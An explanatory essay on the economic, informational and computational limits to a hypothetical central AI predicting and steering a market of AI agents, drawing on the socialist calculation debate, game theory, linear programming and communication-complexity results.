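# Limits on how well a highly capable AI could predict and steer a society of other AIs

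## What it would mean for one AI to predict and steer many others

Predicting and controlling a society of AIs is a problem that involves economics, computer science and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A single very capable system, the central AI, faces many other AI systems, each of which trades, bargains and plans for its own owner, perhaps a person or a firm. The central AI tries to predict what they will all do and to bring about results that serve its own goals or those of whoever runs it. When the society is an economy, the central AI has the role that economists call the planner.

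A better model or a bigger data centre would overcome some of the obstacles facing the central AI, but others might remain however capable it became. Economists were arguing about which obstacles belong in each group decades before anyone had an AI to use as the planner. No central AI of this kind runs an economy today, but the society of AIs it would predict and steer has begun to exist on a small scale.

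### An economy of agents

Here, an agent is any AI, person or firm that chooses actions in pursuit of its own goals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy". It classifies these economies by origin (designed, or arising as people adopt agents) and by permeability, which is how much the sandbox economy and the ordinary human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned and very permeable sandbox economy unless something changes.

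In one example, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and their assistants, A and B, both approach a third agent, C, that handles the booking. A knows that its user cares most about being near the beach, and B knows that its user wants good public transport. Each also knows its user's other requests. A may let B have the booking in return for a payment in a virtual currency, then spend the money on another request that matters more to its user.

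An outsider who wanted to forecast that deal would need facts held by two separate assistants. Forecasting a whole economy is harder still. Tomašev and colleagues point out that there may be no single party with access to the global state of such a system, because many people and organisations control the agents. The agents also keep adjusting to one another, so last month's records describe behaviour that has since changed. The nearest thing to a central AI in their examples is an agent that collects sensor readings from robots and sells summaries of where the other robots are, and though it has a lot of information, it has only what the robots choose to share.

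AI agents have already made deals with each other. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the AI company's employees in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they would sell and buy. Agents built from those interviews then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language, and people stepped in only to hand over the goods. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which a man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

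That market was friendly and easy to watch because Anthropic supplied every agent and ran the market itself. A central AI in the wider world would have neither advantage. Wider adoption is also patchy. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which most consumers were comfortable with an AI's advice but not yet ready to let it control their money. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but they struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

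That weakness may matter for the whole economy. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) ties economic transformation to thresholds in how well agents coordinate, as well as to their individual skills. Introducing the essay, Imas wrote that agents' abilities had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". So the society of AIs discussed here mostly doesn't exist yet, though it is close.

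Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks a single AI governing all the others is less likely than a handful of platforms, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The single central AI is best treated as a limiting case, because a task that is impossible for one system with every advantage will also be impossible for several rivals working separately with partial views.

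### Prediction and steering

Prediction means stating in advance what agents will do, or how likely each outcome is. Steering means acting so that outcomes fall within a chosen target, whether or not anyone foresaw each step. Either can easily happen without the other, though people often confuse them. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but can't change it, while a shopkeeper who bolts the door controls who comes in without knowing who would have tried to enter.

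Prediction and steering can each be detailed or coarse. In the holiday market, a detailed prediction would be that assistant A will give up the room for 30 credits. A coarse one would be that rooms near the beach have a 90% chance of selling out by Thursday. Detailed steering would mean arranging for B's user, and nobody else, to get that particular room.

For coarse steering, Tomašev and colleagues offer a real proposal, which they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Give every user's agent the same amount of virtual currency and let the agents bid for shared resources. The target is that no user ends up preferring another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Whoever runs the auction aims at that pattern and need not forecast who will buy what. (Tomašev and colleagues add that more capable agents may simply bid better, which would spoil the fairness of the result.)

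Coarse prediction is often much easier than detailed prediction. Suppose 10,000 agents each choose between two hotels, independently and at even odds. No forecaster can predict any one agent's choice better than chance, but the share that picks the first hotel will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, because the random differences between individual choices mostly cancel out.

That result depends on the agents choosing independently, and in a society of AIs they may not. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model and react to the same cue in the same way, the share could be near zero or near 100%, and the total is then as hard to predict as a single choice. In the Project Deal market whose trades people honoured, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. But a central AI that also had the agents' model could study them by running it and watching what it does, which it couldn't do with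 agents whose model it lacked.

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes an "economic world model" that would make large-scale predictions by simulation. One layer holds simulated actors, each with objectives, information and a set of feasible actions. Another holds institutions, such as market mechanisms, contracts and accounting rules. The actors and institutions adapt to each other over repeated runs, and a last layer compares the results with real observations and corrects the simulation when it drifts from them. Such a model could get totals roughly right while being wrong about nearly every individual actor.

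A central AI could command agents directly, or it could change the prices and rules they face and let them choose. Commanding more agents does not always get the AI closer to the result it wants. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic problem, studied by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner directly controls most of the vehicles. No strategy open to that planner could both keep every participant willing to take part and withstand competition, and the best result for everyone required decentralised competition. This evidence comes from one model of one problem.

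### A pricing game

Game theory is a compact way to describe what agents will do when each one's best move depends on what the others do. Suppose two sellers of the same product must each choose a high or low price without seeing the other's choice. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which here is just the choice of price. A payoff is what a seller ends up with. Each cell below lists Seller 1's payoff first.

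| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges high** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Seller 1 charges low** | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both sellers charge the high price, they earn 10 each. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both cut, they earn 6 each.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. High/high is not an equilibrium, because either seller could raise its earnings from 10 to 14 by cutting its price. The two outcomes with different prices aren't equilibria either, because the high-priced seller earns 4 and could earn 6 by cutting its price. Low/low is an equilibrium, because a seller who raised its price would drop from 6 to 4.

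It is also the only one, even if the sellers can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the rival charges high with probability *p*. A low price then earns 14*p* + 6(1 − *p*) on average, or 6 + 8*p*. A high price earns 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*. The low price earns 2 + 2*p* more, which is positive for every *p*, so no seller has a reason to charge high even some of the time. Together the sellers collect 12, when they could have had 20 if both charged high.

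A forecaster who knows these payoffs, and that each seller picks whatever earns it the most, can predict both prices without knowing anything else about how either seller thinks. This makes equilibrium an attractive tool for prediction. But the forecast assumes the sellers meet only once. Sellers who expect to meet again can punish each other for cutting prices, which may keep prices high.

The same table also illustrates steering. Suppose a central AI wants high prices and can fine any seller who charges the low price. A fine of 5 reduces the 14 to 9 and each 6 to 1. A seller then earns more by charging the high price whatever its rival does (10 instead of 9 if the rival charges high, 4 instead of 1 if the rival charges low), so high/high becomes the only equilibrium. The only fact about the market that the central AI needs to set this fine is that a price cut never gains a seller more than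 4.

With a fine of 3, however, a lone cutter earns 11 and two cutters earn 3 each. Each seller now does best by charging the opposite of what its rival charges. This gives two equilibria in which one seller charges the high price and the other the low price, and a third in which each chooses between the two prices with equal probability. A central AI that knew every number in the table could not tell from the numbers alone which equilibrium would occur, so by imposing a fine too small to stop all price-cutting, it would have made the market harder to predict.

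### Why growth rates matter more than machine speed

Anyone can check four cells by eye. With *n* sellers and two prices each, the table has 2 to the power *n* cells, which is about a thousand for ten sellers, a billion for thirty, and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A machine that checked a billion billion cells every second would need about 40,000 years to check the table for a hundred sellers. A machine a million times faster would finish in about two weeks, but adding twenty more sellers would push the time back above 40,000 years.

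By contrast, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes only a million steps for a hundred sellers, and a machine a million times faster can handle a hundred times as many sellers in the same time. Computer scientists say that such a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, here the number of sellers. This is what they usually mean by "efficient". The label is rough, since it also covers a method that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps, which would be useless in practice. But it still separates the problems where faster hardware helps a lot from those where it hardly helps.

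A problem with a huge table can still be easy, because a cleverer method may not need to write the table out. In the game above, each of the hundred sellers earns more at the low price whatever the rest do, so it is enough to look at the sellers one at a time. Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of. The general task of finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of search problems called PPAD, and the known proofs that it is hard all rely on unproved assumptions about computation.

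### What would make a limit last

Three things limit a central AI: missing information, its own presence in the society it predicts, and the amount of computation that prediction requires.

Missing information already limits how well small markets of AI agents work. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another, based only on a short chat. When participants ranked ten books, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they served. A central AI that had to rely on those agents' reports would know even less. A longer chat might well improve the agents' accuracy, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

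A different problem is that the central AI is part of the society it predicts, so its forecasts can change what happens. Suppose it announces that the beach rooms will sell out on Thursday. Agents that hear the forecast book on Tuesday, so the rooms sell out early and the forecast is wrong. To get it right, the central AI must account for the effect of its announcement and for agents that guess what it will announce. Keeping the forecast secret helps only until other agents see the central AI act on it.

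As for computation, *Economy of Minds* describes the usual arrangement, in which one controller assigns roles and routes every decision, as a bottleneck and a single point of failure, because all planning has to pass through it. Each new agent also adds to what the controller has to track, which makes it harder for the whole system to learn and adapt. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect gathering and acting on everyone's preferences to become too much for any single coordination point. These are judgements about practice, and they leave open whether a much larger controller would cope.

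A lasting bound is a limit that would remain however much intelligence, data and computing power grew. A shortage of chips that delays a forecast does not qualify, because more computing power would remove the delay. The randomness of a fair coin is a lasting bound, since no amount of thought will predict the next toss, but it is often harmless because the central AI can state the exact odds and for many purposes needs nothing more. Data here can only mean data that someone could in fact collect, and people disagree about whether that includes the contents of every agent's memory or a preference that its owner has never put into words.

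A bound also applies to a particular task, so one that rules out detailed prediction may still allow coarse steering, as with the fine of 5.

There are five competing views about which limits will last. The first, which goes back to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, is that running an economy amounts to solving a very large set of equations, so enough computing power would suffice. The second is Friedrich Hayek's view that central planning cannot work because the knowledge it needs is "inherently dispersed throughout the economy" (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). The third is that prediction itself is the problem, because it changes the agents it describes or provokes them into evading it. The fourth, held by some computer scientists, is that equilibria are too hard to compute even for someone who has all the data. The fifth is that most of these limits matter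 less than they seem to, because a central AI that can set rules, prices and penalties needs to predict very little in order to steer.

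## The case that enough computing power can run an economy

The idea that a large enough computer could run an economy grew out of a reply to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In a 1920 article, Mises argued that rational economic calculation is impossible without markets and trade, as Friedman recounts in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. Mises was mainly concerned with capital goods, such as machines and raw materials. Suppose a planner must build a power line from either copper or aluminium. Engineers can work out how many tonnes each design takes, but the planner also needs to know what else the two metals could have made and how much those things matter. In a market economy, the prices of copper and aluminium roughly reflect this. If the state owns every mine and smelter, nobody trades either metal, so neither has a price and the planner can compare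 only quantities.

### Lange's reply

Lange agreed that a planner needs prices but denied that they must come from a market. In two articles, published in 1936 and 1937, he proposed that a central planning board set them. Households would spend their incomes and choose their jobs freely. The state would own the firms, whose managers would follow two rules: use the mix of inputs that makes the product most cheaply at the board's prices, and expand output until the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals the product's price. The board would then raise the price of anything in shortage, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat the process.

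Suppose copper managers who follow these rules supply 10 tonnes for every unit of price, while the firms that use copper want 120 tonnes minus 20 for every unit of price. The board first guesses a price of 3. Managers supply 30 tonnes, users want 60, and copper runs short. The board then tries 5, and managers supply 50 tonnes while users want only 20. At 4, supply and demand are both 40 tonnes, so the board stops. It finds the right price by watching the stockpile, without knowing either formula.

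A central AI could act as the board, with AI agents as the managers. The agents might follow the two rules more exactly than human managers would, and the board could revise its prices every second instead of every season.

By 1967 Lange thought that even this procedure was out of date. He wrote that he would now answer Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations for all the prices in less than a second. He ended the passage by suggesting that the market is itself "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, a critic's account of Chile's attempt at computer-aided planning in the early 1970s, quotes this part of the passage.

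Trial and error in a real market also wastes resources. While the price of copper is wrong, firms build the wrong factories and workers train for the wrong jobs. A computer can try and reject thousands of wrong prices before anyone starts building. In Lange's view, a machine can do any calculation the market does, but faster and without that waste.

### Planning as a set of equations

The simplest planning equations come from the economist Wassily Leontief, whose input-output tables record how much of each product goes into making every other. Most governments publish such tables, though they measure the flows in money and group products into broad sectors.

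Take an economy with two products, electricity and steel. Making them uses up some of each.

| | To make 1 unit of electricity | To make 1 unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity used** | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Steel used** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Call this table *A*. Households want 12 units of electricity and 18 of steel for themselves, which is the final demand *d*. The planner has to find the total outputs *x*, which must cover both what households take and what the two industries consume along the way. In symbols, *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Written out, with *x*₁ for electricity and *x*₂ for steel:

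*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 12

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 18

Collecting terms gives 0.8*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂ = 12 and −0.4*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ = 18. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 1.5*x*₂ = 48, so *x*₂ = 32 and *x*₁ = 27. The economy must make 27 units of electricity to deliver 12, because its industries use the other 15.

The planner can also reach the totals of 27 and 32 in rounds, starting with the 12 units of electricity and 18 of steel that households want. Making those takes 7.8 units of electricity and 6.6 of steel, making these inputs takes another 3.54 and 3.78, and so on. Each round roughly halves the remaining gap, and after ten rounds the running totals are within 0.02 of 27 and 32. The amounts added shrink toward zero only if the economy is productive, meaning roughly that it doesn't use up more in making things than it gets out. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric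 Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) states the exact condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of *A*, which is the factor by which the gap is multiplied each round in the long run. This eigenvalue must be below 1, and here it is 0.5.

Working in rounds matters a great deal when the input-output table is large. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) reopened Lange's side of the debate using newer computer science. They argued that the computers of the day could already plan an economy in detail, provided the planner chose its algorithms carefully.

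Round numbers show why the choice of algorithm decides the matter. Suppose an economy has ten million products. Solving the equations by elimination, as in the two-sector example, takes about 7 × 10²⁰ additions and multiplications. A machine doing a billion of these a second, a rate that the best supercomputers of 1993 already exceeded, would need more than 20,000 years. But most products use only a few others directly. If each one has about a hundred direct inputs, a single round takes two billion operations, or two seconds. Twenty rounds take 40 seconds, and if each halves the gap, they shrink it by a factor of a million. (The fastest machines now do about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so even the wasteful method would take them only minutes of arithmetic.)

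Planning for individuals instead of industries makes the problem bigger. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) points out that a planner choosing among a thousand goods at ten quality levels for each of 100,000 people faces a billion decisions. Samothrakis's scheme cuts this down by sorting citizens into consumption profiles, each a standard basket of goods, and by recalculating the plan every night. In his experiments, an ordinary computer could easily plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones, though that is far short of ten million.

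### Prices without a market

Leontief's equation assumes there is only one way to make each product, so the planner has no choices to make and only calculates how much of everything to produce. Mises's planner had a harder problem, because copper and aluminium each had many uses and there was not enough of either for all of them.

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a method for such choices, now called linear programming. It finds the most valuable plan that stays within a set of limits. The plan's value, and the amount that counts against each limit, are calculated by multiplying each quantity in the plan by a fixed number and adding the results.

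Suppose a planner has 100 units of steel and 80 of labour. A tractor takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, and a truck takes 1 of steel and 2 of labour. The planner values a tractor at 4 points and a truck at 5. With *t* tractors and *k* trucks, the planner wants to maximise 4*t* + 5*k* while 2*t* + *k* is at most 100 and *t* + 2*k* is at most 80. The best plan is 40 tractors and 20 trucks, which scores 260 points and uses all the steel and labour.

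If the planner gets one more unit of steel, the best plan shifts slightly and its value rises to 261. One more unit of labour would raise it to 262 instead. These gains, 1 for steel and 2 for labour, are the multipliers of the two limits, and they behave like prices. At those prices, the inputs to a tractor cost 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 points, which is what a tractor is worth, and the inputs to a truck cost 5. If an engineer proposes a pump that takes one unit of steel and one of labour, its inputs cost 3 points. If the pump is worth only 2 points, the engineer can see that it isn't worth making without reworking the national plan.

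Those prices came out of the same calculation as the plan, without a market and without anyone owning the steel. Every linear program has a dual, a second program in which the unknowns are the multipliers, and solving one exactly also gives the solution to the other. This is the computational view's strongest answer to Mises, because it provides a common measure for comparing copper with aluminium, which he thought only trade could provide.

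### What the 2026 algorithm changes

Solving a linear program takes more computation than solving Leontief's equation, but the extra amount is manageable. Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method in 1979, and in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced interior point methods, which approach the best plan through the middle of the range of possible plans (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*). Each step of a standard interior point method amounts to solving one system of linear equations, so solving the whole program means solving many such systems in a row.

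As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the worst-case running time of these methods depends on how many bits it takes to write down the data. Longer numbers make each multiplication take more work and also raise the guaranteed limit on the number of multiplications. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many numbers the problem contains, and the intermediate results must not grow out of control. The mathematician Stephen Smale put the search for such an algorithm on his list of the great problems for the 21st century, and Dadush and colleagues still described it as an outstanding open question on October 20, 2026.

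Five weeks later, on November 24, OpenAI solved the problem by releasing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. It is one of several AI-produced results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The algorithm strengthens the computational view because it guarantees that the number of steps needed to solve any linear plan is polynomial in the plan's size, however precise the figures.

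But it changes little about what a planner could do in practice. Planners could already solve linear programs in polynomial time, and the dependence on digits mattered little because economic data seldom have more than a few meaningful ones. For some plans, the stronger guarantee already existed. Éva Tardos found a strongly polynomial method in the 1980s for shipping goods through a network at the lowest cost, and Dadush and colleagues extended this in 2024 to networks where some of the flow is lost or multiplied on the way, as when electricity is lost in a long cable.

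Another result from the same day disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It showed that the simplex method, a standard technique for linear programming, cannot run in polynomial time in the worst case if it moves only between exact corners of the range of possible plans. Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance, because the smallest example in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and working versions of the simplex method don't keep to exact corners.

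### Prices that never settle

Lange's original procedure, raising prices in a shortage and cutting them in a surplus, does not always lead to the right prices. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf published an example in which it never does. Lange admitted in 1967 that everyone in the debate had "assumed without question" that it eventually would.

Scarf's economy has three agents and three goods. Each agent owns one unit of the good with the same number. Agent 1 wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, agent 2 of goods 2 and 3, and agent 3 of goods 3 and 1. If the prices are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, agent 1 sells its good for *p*₁ and can afford *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of each good it wants, and the others' purchases follow the same pattern. When all three prices are equal, each agent buys half a unit of each good it wants, so supply equals demand for every good.

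Suppose the board starts with prices of 1, 2 and 3. The agents ask for 1.08 units of good 1, 0.73 of good 2 and 1.15 of good 3, but only one unit of each is available. The board must therefore cut the price of good 2 and raise the price of good 3, which is already the most expensive.

If the board adjusts prices smoothly, changing each at a rate equal to the shortage, the sum of the squared prices stays at 14, because agents spend exactly what they earn and so the shortages and surpluses always cancel out in value. The product of the three prices also stays constant, at 6, because of the pattern of demand in this economy. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 14 would have a product of about 10.1, so the prices can never become equal, and they circle forever. If the board changes prices in small separate steps instead, they drift slowly outwards.

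This does serious damage to the scheme of 1936, since a board that watches only its stockpiles could go round in circles without knowing why. It does less damage to the computer of 1967. A machine that has the three agents' demands can solve for the equal prices directly, with no need to grope towards them. And a real market that adjusted its prices by the same rule would circle too, so the example gives markets no advantage over planners. It does take away the most attractive feature of Lange's scheme, which was that the board did not need to know anyone's demands. (Solving directly may also be very hard in large economies with more complicated demands, a problem that computer scientists have studied closely.)

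### Increasing returns and indivisible goods

Leontief's table and Kantorovich's programs both assume that doubling an output doubles its inputs, which isn't true in many industries. Suppose a railway's track costs 1,000 a year however many trains run, and each journey adds 1. The average cost per journey is 3 at 500 journeys and 2 at 1,000, so no single number in the table is right for every level of traffic.

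Lange's second rule also fails here. It sets the fare at the marginal cost, which is 1, so a railway with 500 journeys takes in 500, spends 1,500 and loses 1,000. It would make the same loss whether the line was worth building or not. To decide whether to build it, the board has to estimate its total benefit to passengers, which it can't learn from the fare or from a shortage of tickets.

Samothrakis calls the assumption of linearity "tremendously problematic" and replaces each fixed number in the table with a curve. Managers would report how much milk they need for one pound of cheese, for two pounds, and so on, and the computer would solve the equations repeatedly, updating the numbers each time. His method is guaranteed to find the best solution only when the problem is convex, meaning that any blend of two workable plans is also workable, and increasing returns violate that condition.

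So do goods that come only in whole units. Suppose a planner has 10 units of steel for new plants. There is one site for a large plant, which takes 6 units of steel and produces 10 units of output, and there are two sites for small plants, each of which takes 5 and produces 8. The linear programming solution is the large plant and four fifths of a small one, for an output of 16.4. Nobody can build four fifths of a plant, and dropping the partial plant leaves an output of 10. The best plan that can be built is two small plants and no large one, which produces 16.

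Finding the best plan when quantities must be whole numbers is, in general, NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check efficiently. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among the problems that AI has not yet solved. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so any limit on planning that relies on this assumption is conditional for now.

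NP-hardness may not limit a planner much in practice, because it concerns worst cases and exact answers, and a planner can often accept a plan within 1% of the best. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thinks we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. If the best plan calls for a fractional number of bakeries, a country with 10,000 of them loses almost nothing by rounding to a whole number. Rounding matters most for a few very large projects, such as a national grid or a chip factory, but the planner may have few enough options for those to compare them one by one.

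### What the planner must already know

The computational view therefore has a strong case on the computing itself, but its weak point is the data. The two-sector plan needed four coefficients and two demands, while a plan for ten million products with a hundred direct inputs each needs a billion coefficients. An error in one of them can cause a shortage that a faster computer would not prevent. Suppose a unit of electricity really takes 0.5 units of steel, but the planner's table lists 0.4. The planner orders 27 units of electricity and 32 of steel as before, but only 15.3 units of steel reach households, 15% less than the 18 they wanted.

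A planner doesn't need the full table. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* describes a procedure, devised by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud, in which the centre starts with just one workable plan for each firm. The centre proposes prices, each firm replies with the production plan that would be most valuable at those prices, and the centre gradually learns what every firm can do. The procedure assumes that any blend of a firm's past replies is also possible, so indivisible plants would mislead the centre. The centre must also know from the start what resources exist, which patterns of consumption are acceptable and how to rank them, just as the planner in the earlier example had to be given the tractor's 4 points and the truck's 5.

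Supporters of planning often state the assumptions behind their case openly. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, from Cockshott's pages at the University of Glasgow, takes the plan's targets as given. It also assumes that the planners effectively own all the means of production and so can move them wherever the plan requires. Samothrakis has factories and citizens send in new figures every day, and assumes that they all have an interest in cooperating. A central AI could not count on that from agents that work for rival owners, because an agent that gains by overstating its needs may well do so. In Fernández Salguero's recent simulation, a planner outperformed simulated markets, but it received the true production table at the start.

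Hayek's reply to Lange was that nobody could ever hand a planner such a table.

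## The case that the knowledge a planner needs cannot be gathered

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought that Lange had answered the wrong question. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that anyone with all the relevant facts could find the best use of resources by logic alone. But he wrote that the facts "are never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind".

He had come to this view by asking what economists mean when they say that a whole society is in equilibrium. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) gave the example of house-building, where brickmakers, plumbers and savers all prepare for some number of new houses. If the brickmakers prepare for 1,000 and the plumbers for 800, somebody's plan must fail whatever else happens. Equilibrium means that the plans fit together, so an economist who assumes it has already assumed that people know enough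 about each other to make their plans fit. Hayek gave the name "Division of Knowledge" to the question of who knows what. He thought it at least as important as the division of labour, and complained that economists had ignored it.

Over the next three decades he made four claims about this knowledge, which later writers often treat as one. Knowledge is dispersed among many people. Part of it is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot readily state it or pass it on. Part of it comes into being only when people act and compete. And in anything as complex as an economy, even a good theory predicts only the general pattern of events. A central AI with perfect communications would overcome the dispersal of knowledge, but it would still lack the facts that nobody has discovered yet.

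### Dispersed facts and the price of tin

Hayek's examples of dispersed knowledge are everyday facts, such as a machine that stands idle half the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a cargo steamer about to sail half empty. People nearby know these facts and can profit from them, but only for a short time. A statistical office loses them because it has to combine things that differ in location and quality. A national total for steel doesn't show that forty tonnes of the right grade are in a yard next to the factory that needs them.

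Prices avoid the problem by passing on very little information. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, its users economise, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know about the mine. They would respond the same way if tin had become scarce because somebody found a new use for it.

This argument is about whether knowledge can be transmitted to a planner. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result as the market. He added that such a mind would still have to attach an index of value to each resource, as Kantorovich's multipliers do.

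The case against statistics is also weaker now, because a central AI that received every agent's transaction records would not need to lump the steel together. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, compared modern data to an X-ray machine for the world economy and predicted that planning would grow. Masala (2024), in *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason*, rejects that view with Hayek's argument that what people know changes with every action and every dealing with someone else, so they keep revising their plans. Any picture of the economy is therefore out of date, though one taken every second would be much less so than an annual census.

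Masala also discusses a 2019 book by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, who point out that Walmart and Amazon already run very large planned systems. Hayek's 1945 essay contains a reply. Even a large, highly mechanised plant depends on the market around it for roof tiles, stationery and many other things that its plan doesn't cover. Walmart can buy what it failed to foresee, but a planner in charge of everything would have no outside market to buy from.

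Simulations have not settled which side is right, because it is difficult to give the planner and the market the same task. Fernández Salguero argues that a fair test must not give either one the true state of the economy while the other has to discover it. His own planner started with the production table and every plant's capacity, but received only a noisy signal of consumer demand. The simulated market used a different network of technologies, and he acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete.

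### How many numbers the agents must exchange

The economist Leonid Hurwicz began to formalize the transmission problem mathematically in a 1960 paper. In his model, each agent privately knows its own tastes, resources and techniques. The agents exchange messages, and an agent's reply can depend only on the messages it has seen and its own private facts. The process stops when it reaches a message that every agent accepts, and a fixed rule then turns that message into an allocation. Markets and Lange's board with its managers both fit this description, so Hurwicz could compare different systems by how many numbers the final message must contain.

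In a market, the final message lists the prices and everyone's trades. With *n* agents and *L* goods, it contains *n*(*L* − 1) independent numbers, because only relative prices matter, and the remaining numbers follow from the budgets and the balance of supply and demand. That is six numbers for Scarf's economy of three agents and three goods, and 999 numbers per agent for an economy with a million agents and a thousand goods.

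During the 1970s, Hurwicz and others proved that no process can always reach an efficient result with fewer numbers than a price system uses. A result is efficient if no change could help one agent without hurting another. The proof assumes no increasing returns or indivisible goods, and it rules out tricks such as packing two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Hayek was right that prices reduce the information that agents must exchange. But the result holds whoever announces the prices, and a central AI could easily exchange a thousand numbers with each agent.

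Agents may have to communicate far more information when goods are indivisible and agents want them in combination. Suppose agent 1 values a beach room and a train ticket at 10 together and at nothing separately, while agent 2 values either one, or both, at 6. Total value is highest, at 10, when agent 1 gets both. Separate prices for the room and the ticket cannot produce this allocation. Agent 2 will buy neither only if each costs at least 6, but then the pair costs at least 12, which is more than agent 1 will pay.

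Prices do work if they are set for whole bundles and separately for each agent. Suppose the seller charges agent 1 nothing for a single item and 9 for the pair, and charges agent 2 a price of 7 for either item or the pair. Agent 1 buys the pair and gains 1, agent 2 buys nothing, and the seller collects 9, the most that any allocation would bring in at these prices. The prices also prove that this allocation is the best one. Total value is the sum of the agents' gains and the seller's revenue, and each of these is as large as the prices allow, so no other allocation can have a total value above 10.

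In 2006 the computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the allocation with the greatest total value must reveal supporting prices of this kind, even if it never refers to money. With two agents, the messages must establish that agent 1 would gain no more by switching to any other bundle than agent 2 would lose. Each agent's messages reflect only its own values, so for each such bundle they must together fix a number between agent 1's possible gain and agent 2's possible loss, and that number is how much more the other bundle costs.

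Each bundle has its own such price, and thirty goods form 2³⁰ bundles, so each agent may have about a billion values to report. Nisan and Segal showed that, in the worst case, no coding scheme can avoid this exponential growth. Even if every bundle is worth either 0 or 1, two agents dividing 30 goods may have to exchange at least 155 million bits. That is only about 19 megabytes, which a home internet connection can carry in a couple of seconds. But for 100 goods the minimum is about 10²⁹ bits, which would take some 3,200 years over a link carrying a billion billion bits a second.

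This bound counts only the bits that must pass between the agents, so it holds however fast they can think and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. Accepting an approximate answer may not help much. With two agents, selling all the goods as one lot to whichever agent values the lot more always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value, but Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above half also takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of goods.

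Still, the bound supports Hayek's side less than it may seem, because it also applies to markets, and no market finds the best allocation of 100 such goods in the worst case. The worst case also requires values with no pattern, while an agent that wants "any three adjoining rooms" can describe its values in those four words. And an AI agent's values can't take more bits to describe than its program and memory contain, so the agent could convey them fully by sending both, provided the central AI had enough computing power to run it.

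### Paying agents to tell the truth

Agents that can report their values accurately may prefer to misreport them. Suppose a central AI has two supercomputer slots to allocate, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Agent A needs both and values the pair at 10. Agent B wants only the morning slot, which it values at 7, and agent C wants only the afternoon slot, which it values at 6. The best allocation gives the morning to B and the afternoon to C, for a total value of 13.

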